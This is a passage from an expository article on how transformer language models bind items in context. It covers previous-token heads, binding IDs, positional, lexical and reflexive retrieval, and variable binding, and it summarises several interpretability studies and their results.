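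So a transformer can bring a stored pair into its activations whenever it reads "Alan", but reading about Alan Baker doesn't add a new pair to its weights, which would take further training. A previous-token head therefore solves only the working-memory half of Jackendoff's problem, because nothing in the circuit makes a temporary binding permanent.

### Bindings inside bindings

Van der Velde and de Kamps use the sentence "The cat that the dog bites chases the mouse" to show that one binding can be part of another. The cat both is bitten and chases. The phrase "the cat that the dog bites" fills the role of chaser and has its own roles and fillers.

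Previous-token writes can be nested in a simple way. Suppose that a text begins a b c and that the model has two previous-token heads in successive layers, with OV matrices V₁ and V₂. After the first head has acted, the stream at b is u(b) + V₁ · u(a). The second head copies this entire vector to the position of c, where the stream becomes

u(c) + V₁ · u(b) + V₂ · u(b) + V₂ · V₁ · u(a)

The last term is a copy of a copy. The second head binds the filler "b preceded by a", which is itself a binding, to "previous token". Unlike a nested tensor product, the stream stays the same length. The stream's four terms are an example of the sum that Musat and colleagues derive for any two heads that act in turn, where each term has its own subspace.

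Nested bindings can quickly outgrow the space in the residual stream. A head copies every term at the position it attends to, so each layer with H heads can multiply the number of terms by H + 1. With 12 heads per layer, there can be 13 transformed token embeddings after one layer, 169 after two and about 23 trillion after twelve. To keep them all separate, the stream would have to grow at the same rate. Dividing a stream of 768 dimensions among 169 terms leaves between four and five dimensions for each. A trained model must therefore discard most of these terms or let them overlap. The analysis shows which nested bindings an architecture permits, but not how many of them a large language model uses.

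The number of layers also limits how deeply a transformer can nest copies in a single pass. All the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them writes to it, so a head can copy only what earlier layers have written. Each further level of nesting therefore needs another layer, and a model with twelve layers can nest at most twelve copies. This limit need not rule out a transformer as a model of human language, because people also lose track of deeply nested clauses.

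The levels also have different codes, V₁ for the previous token and V₂ · V₁ for the one before it, so a later component has to learn to read each level separately. In a grammar, by contrast, the same rule for a noun phrase applies at every depth.

Even with enough layers and space, nesting "previous token" would not represent the grammatical structure of the sentence about the cat. At "chases", the previous-token write contains "bites". A chain of five copies would bring "cat" to the same position, but in the role "five tokens back". If the dog became "the big dog", the cat would be six tokens back but still the one chasing. To bind "cat" to the role of chaser in both sentences, the model needs heads that find it by its grammatical relation to the verb instead of its distance.

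## Do transformers use the same device to bind things that are not neighbours?

Since a previous-token head pairs only neighbours, language models must have other ways to bind items that are further apart. The mechanisms researchers have found, using short texts about people, drinks, boxes and variables, differ mainly in what marks two items as belonging together. A previous-token head marks B with a copy of its partner, A. Several other mechanisms use a mark independent of both items, such as "second pair".

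### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. The model has to connect Bob with Thailand before it can answer Bangkok. They proposed that it gives the members of each pair a shared tag, or **binding ID**, by simple addition:

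vector at the k-th person = f(person) + p(k)

vector at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

The vectors p(k) and c(k) depend on k but not on the names. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches his.

They tested this in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. They replaced the vector at "France" with the vector of a country from another text, where it belonged to someone else. The model now connected Alice with the new country. If a country's vector contained a copy of the name of the person it belonged to, the new vector would have carried the wrong name, and the model would have found no match when asked about Alice.

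Next, they swapped only the IDs. Averaging over 500 samples cancelled out the particular countries and left the difference between the second country's ID and the first's. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because the model now paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the people's IDs as well brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

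The IDs also worked across tasks. In a capitals task with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 88 per cent with the task's own IDs and 87 per cent with IDs from a task that lists all the entities before any of their attributes. In that task, other items always come between the members of a pair, so a previous-token head couldn't bind them. IDs from a task with short biographies gave only 47 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model bound items more directly, so the mechanism isn't universal.

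Altering the items' rotary encodings to change their apparent positions hardly affected the answers, so the ID is not simply a token's position in the text. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), later studies commonly found that models represent the order of the items and align one list with the other, such as the second box with the second fruit. Like a shared phase in binding by synchrony, the ID is arbitrary in that it carries no information about what the items are.

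### Three ways to retrieve an item

Order is easy to represent with two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups of items. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks.

Their main experiment used pairs of texts like these:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
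| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They took the vector at the last token of the second text, from the layer just before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it into the model's run on the first text. They then used the model's new answer to determine what information the vector carries.

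| What the inserted vector carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The group's place in the list, "second" | jam |
| The name in the question, "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call retrieval by the group's place *positional*, retrieval by the partner's name *lexical*, and retrieval by a pointer to the answer itself *reflexive*. In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal was reliable near the beginning and end, but in the middle it determined only about 20 per cent of answers. Many of the other middle answers came from groups close to the right one.

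The reflexive kind is useful when the answer comes before the word it is bound to, as when "Tim loves tea" is followed by "Who loves tea?" A token can't attend to later tokens, so the model can't copy "tea" back to Tim's position, but it can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the pointer is just the answer. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which did not occur in the first. With this change, the inserted vector no longer made the model give the second text's answer. A vector from one layer later did make it answer "cod", so the earlier vector held something that the model still had to use to look up the answer.

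They combined the three signals in a formula for the score of each group i:

scoreᵢ = w · N(i; P, σ²) + (lexical bonus if i = L) + (reflexive bonus if i = R)

P, L and R are the groups the three signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ is greatest in the middle of the list. If σ is 0.5, the group next to P gets 14 per cent of P's positional bonus. If σ is 2, it gets 88 per cent, so position alone hardly separates the two groups.

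For a small Gemma model, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. A formula that used only the exact place in the list scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every group the same probability. Removing the lexical bonus reduced the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer was the last item in its group, but made almost no difference when the answer was the first item.

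### Is lexical retrieval a previous-token write over a longer distance?

For lexical retrieval to work, the vector at "ale" must contain information about Ann that a later question about her can match. A previous-token head would provide this if the text read "Ann ale". Both schemes work in only one direction, because the model can copy an earlier item's identity to a later item but not the reverse.

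In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in the keys of attention heads. They gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of nine pairs, such as "the jam is in box Z", and asked which box held one of the items. They isolated the part of the query-key match that depends on the item's identity by changing only "jam" to "pen". In a separate comparison, they isolated the part that depends on the pair's place in the list.

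The key at a box's label contained both kinds of information. Exchanging either kind between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention from the right box to the wrong one, and exchanging both moved most of it. So the label "Z" carries an identity tag that refers to the jam as well as an order tag, and the model uses both.

The item named in the question also seems to provide the query directly, as the current token does in an induction head. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped that item from attending to any of the earlier items, accuracy fell only from 98 to 90 per cent. The model could therefore usually use the name in the question to find the item's partner, without first fetching a tag from the list.

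But a previous-token head couldn't write this tag, because the partners are not neighbours and the distance between them varies from task to task. In "The toy is in box B", three words separate the toy from the box's label. In "John fills a cup with beer", one word separates the beer from the cup and four separate it from John. Two of the models Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied used lexical retrieval on both kinds of text, so copying from one fixed distance would not be enough. These models need either several heads that copy from different distances or a head that finds the partner by its relation to the other item. Lexical retrieval therefore uses the same kind of tag as the previous-token scheme, but it needs a more flexible way to select what to copy.

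### Names and registers

The mechanism most like the previous-token write comes from a model trained on simple computer programs. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, generated programs with 16 assignments, such as b = 8 or q = b, and a final query for the value of one variable. Finding that value could take up to four steps, and the programs also contained distractor chains of assignments. Their 38-million-parameter transformer learned to answer more than 99.9 per cent of the queries correctly.

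Suppose the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the model is asked for z. To follow the number through the model, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 in a copy of the program and inserted vectors from the copy's run into the original run. If inserting a vector changed the answer, that vector carried the number. The number generally moved along the right-hand sides, from the "8" to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and then to the "z" in the question.

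Each of these positions also needs the variable's name, so that later lines can find the number. In the vectors on the right-hand side, 10 components predicted the number and 26 predicted the variable on the left. Swapping the number components between programs had the expected effect on the answer in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping the name components in 87 per cent. The value's position therefore carries the variable's name as well as the number. In b = 8, the name comes two tokens before the value, so a head that always copies from two positions back could write it there, but the researchers did not identify the head that does.

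The next step resembles induction. In q = b, the model matches the "b" to the position tagged with the name b and copies the 8 from there. The position that receives the 8 is already tagged with q, so the 8 is now bound to q as well.

The model could combine names with numbers they were never paired with during training, which suggests that it doesn't memorise each pairing. However, there are only 26 possible names, and the model might use a separate direction for each one, so the experiment can't show that the rule would work for a new name.

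The mechanism also remains partly unexplained. The model kept a shortcut from early in training that copies the number on the first line directly to the end. When the answer was on a later line, the model could follow chains of up to 13 steps, although the heads Wu and colleagues traced for successive steps were in only four layers. The model may join several links in parallel, for example by tracing z to b at one position while finding the value of b at another.

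In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) used explicit roles called registers. Their two-layer transformers read triples such as "Store Reg1 Sym3" and compared each symbol with the one most recently stored in the same register. The register's name comes right before the symbol, so a previous-token head could bind the two. The key at the symbol's position carried the register and the instruction to store or ignore the symbol. Changing the register in the key or the query redirected attention and changed the answer as predicted in every test.

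The models developed this mechanism only when any symbol could go into any register. When each register had its own set of symbols, the models could solve the training task without it. They scored 77 or 89 per cent on new pairings of registers and symbols, depending on the version of the task. Models trained on shared symbols, with only 5 per cent withheld from a register, scored 99.7 per cent.

### Roles defined by repetition

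A different kind of tag appears when a model has to learn a rule. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern, either ABA (such as "dog cat dog") or ABB, and asked it to complete a third. They chose the tokens at random so that the model couldn't rely on which words usually go together. It was right 95 per cent of the time.

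They attribute this to three groups of heads. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* find which earlier token in an example matches the example's third token. They appear to copy that earlier token's place in the example instead of its identity. A previous-token head does the reverse, choosing a token by its place and copying its identity. *Symbolic induction heads* then predict whether A or B should come next, and *retrieval heads* find the token with the predicted role in the unfinished example.

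To separate roles from tokens, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "dog cat dog" and "cat dog dog". Both end in "dog", which has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the outputs of certain heads from one context to the other shifted the model towards the answer for the other rule. Removing the most important heads of any of the three groups drove the probability of the right answer towards zero.

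The outputs of the first two groups retained some information about the particular tokens, so the tags aren't perfectly abstract. But the symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.13. So a large model can have both the circuit that depends on previous-token writes and a separate one that works with abstract roles.

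### A task that induction could solve

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on a task that seems ideal for a previous-token head. Each text contained two pairs followed by the first member of one of them, and the network had to predict that member's partner. For illustration, "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should be followed by "tall". The tokens used in training were arbitrary, and the pairings changed from text to text. A previous-token head could mark "tall" with "Bob", and an induction head could match the last "Bob" to that mark. The transformer had the same design as GPT-2 small, so it could implement this circuit.

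They then tested whether the model used a binding ID instead. They averaged the last token's vectors over many texts, separately for questions about the first pair and questions about the second. In a new text, they kept all the tokens the same but, at every layer, subtracted the average for the pair being asked about and added the other average. The model switched to the other pair's attribute in up to 100 per cent of trials.

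The added vector can't have contained the new answer, because it was an average over texts with many different attributes. The averages also didn't include the entities in the test questions. To answer "friendly" instead of "tall", the model had to find that word in the text, so the vector worked as an address.

The swap should not have affected a circuit that relied only on matching identities. If the last "Bob" attends only to a position marked "Bob", the information "first pair" is irrelevant and the answer stays "tall". The simple induction circuit therefore cannot fully describe this model.

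Li and Webb found more evidence by searching for the heads responsible. They compared texts that had the same pairs in opposite orders, like "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The right answer is "friendly" in both. They copied each head's output at the last token from the first text into the second. A head that carries "Alice" or "friendly" would change nothing, but one that carries "first pair" would push the model towards "tall". The push towards "tall" came mainly from two heads in the first layer.

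A first-layer head acts too early to read what a previous-token head writes. But it can match the second "Alice" to the first, since both have the same embedding, and copy the first one's position vector. Later heads can then use that position to fetch the attribute beside the first "Alice". Li and Webb found these heads mainly in the fourth to sixth layers. The process fits induction by Q-composition, though they don't describe it in those terms.

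### What the swap leaves open

The tag may be less abstract than the name "binding ID" suggests. The first entity is always the first token in the text and the second entity is always the third token, so the experiment can't distinguish a tag for "first pair" from a tag for "first position". Unlike Feng and Steinhardt, Li and Webb did not vary the positions. They also changed only the vector at the question, so the swap doesn't show that the attributes carry matching IDs.

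A successful swap also does not show that identity tags are absent. The additions accumulate from layer to layer, so together they may outweigh the model's own signal and override an identity match that normally contributes to the answer. A direct test would change the previous-token write at "tall" from "Bob" to "Alice" and leave the signal at the question unchanged. If the answer changed, the model would be using the identity tag too. They did not run this test.

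The swap changed only 23 per cent of the answers when the training data had a vocabulary of five tokens, but nearly all of them with every larger vocabulary. If the two pairs contain four different tokens, a five-token vocabulary allows 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 240 texts, which a network this size could easily memorise.

*Role bias*, in which some tokens appeared only as entities during training and others only as attributes, also reduced the effect. The swap worked in 100 per cent of trials when no tokens were restricted in this way, but in only 44 per cent when all of them were. Li and Webb tested these networks on texts in which the two groups exchanged roles, so a failed swap could mean that the network used another method or that it couldn't handle the unfamiliar texts.

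They conclude that diverse data is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. This fits the results for registers, where models needed to see the same symbols in different roles. But the success rate of the swap measures how much a network depends on a tag for the pair, not how general its solution is. For example, a perfect induction circuit based on previous-token writes would score zero even though it would work for every token.

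In their experiments with ABA and ABB rules, transformers with a vocabulary of 100 tokens reached high accuracy on new texts while a similar swap still worked only 5 per cent of the time. The swap became effective in these models after much more training. With ten rules instead of two, the swap worked 95 per cent of the time as soon as the models had learned the task. A network can therefore generalise before it develops the tag, at least to texts like those in training.

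The most surprising result is that the swap worked in 100 per cent of trials on the pairing task even in a plain MLP, which has no attention and therefore no previous-token or induction heads. The MLP received the vectors for all the tokens side by side. Li and Webb don't know how it implements the binding.

This result supports their view that the tag doesn't depend on the transformer's architecture. It also limits what we can learn about mechanisms from the swap. With two pairs, many networks would solve the task by first working out which pair the question is about and then selecting that pair's attribute. Reversing the choice of pair would change the answer whether a network had made that choice with attention heads or in some other way, so the transformer and the MLP may share little beyond this intermediate step.

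### Identity tags and arbitrary tags

An *identity tag* carries information about an item's partner, as the previous-token write does. An *arbitrary tag* gives both items a label that doesn't depend on what they are.

| | Identity tag | Arbitrary tag |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "ale" carries "Ann" | "Ann" and "ale" both carry "first group" |
| How retrieval works | The name in the question matches the tag | The name leads to a tag, and the tag leads to the partner |
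| Direction | An earlier item can mark a later one | Either item can lead to the other |
| Two people called Ann | Their drinks have the same tag | Their drinks have different tags |
| Long lists | Precise if the names differ | Neighbouring tags are easy to confuse |

Identity tags suit long lists better because the words distinguish the pairs. "Ann" and "Pete" are as different in the tenth and eleventh groups as in the first and second, whereas order tags become harder to distinguish as the list grows. Feng and Steinhardt found a similar limit when they varied binding IDs continuously. New combinations of existing IDs often worked, but the model confused two items when their IDs were too close together.

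Arbitrary tags take up less space than identity tags. In the heads that Lee and colleagues examined, the order of the pairs took up two or three dimensions, while the identities of the items took up nine or ten. A single arbitrary tag can also join a whole group, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. With identity tags, the instrument would need separate copies of the musician and the style so that the model could retrieve it from either.

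A shared tag doesn't record who did what. Both names could carry the tag "first sentence" in "Pat loves Jody" and in "Jody loves Pat", so the model needs something else to distinguish the lover from the beloved. Feng and Steinhardt's formula uses separate tag vectors for people and countries, p(k) and c(k), which mark the kind of item as well as the pair. A previous-token write contains the partner's identity and, through the OV matrix, its role as the previous token.

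Neither kind of tag determines which items belong together. A previous-token head always pairs neighbours, but for boxes and their contents, some other part of the model has to work out the pairs from the grammar or the layout before the model can write either tag.

The two kinds of retrieval can also work in sequence. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. The model was given a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and had to name the letter inside the star. At the word "star", 16 heads matched the word to the image and produced a pointer to the panel with the star. Later heads used the pointer to read the letter.

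They replaced the output of these 16 heads with the output from a run on a different image and question. In 86 per cent of cases, the model gave the letter in its own image at the location of the other run's target panel. The heads had found the panel by its content but passed on its location.
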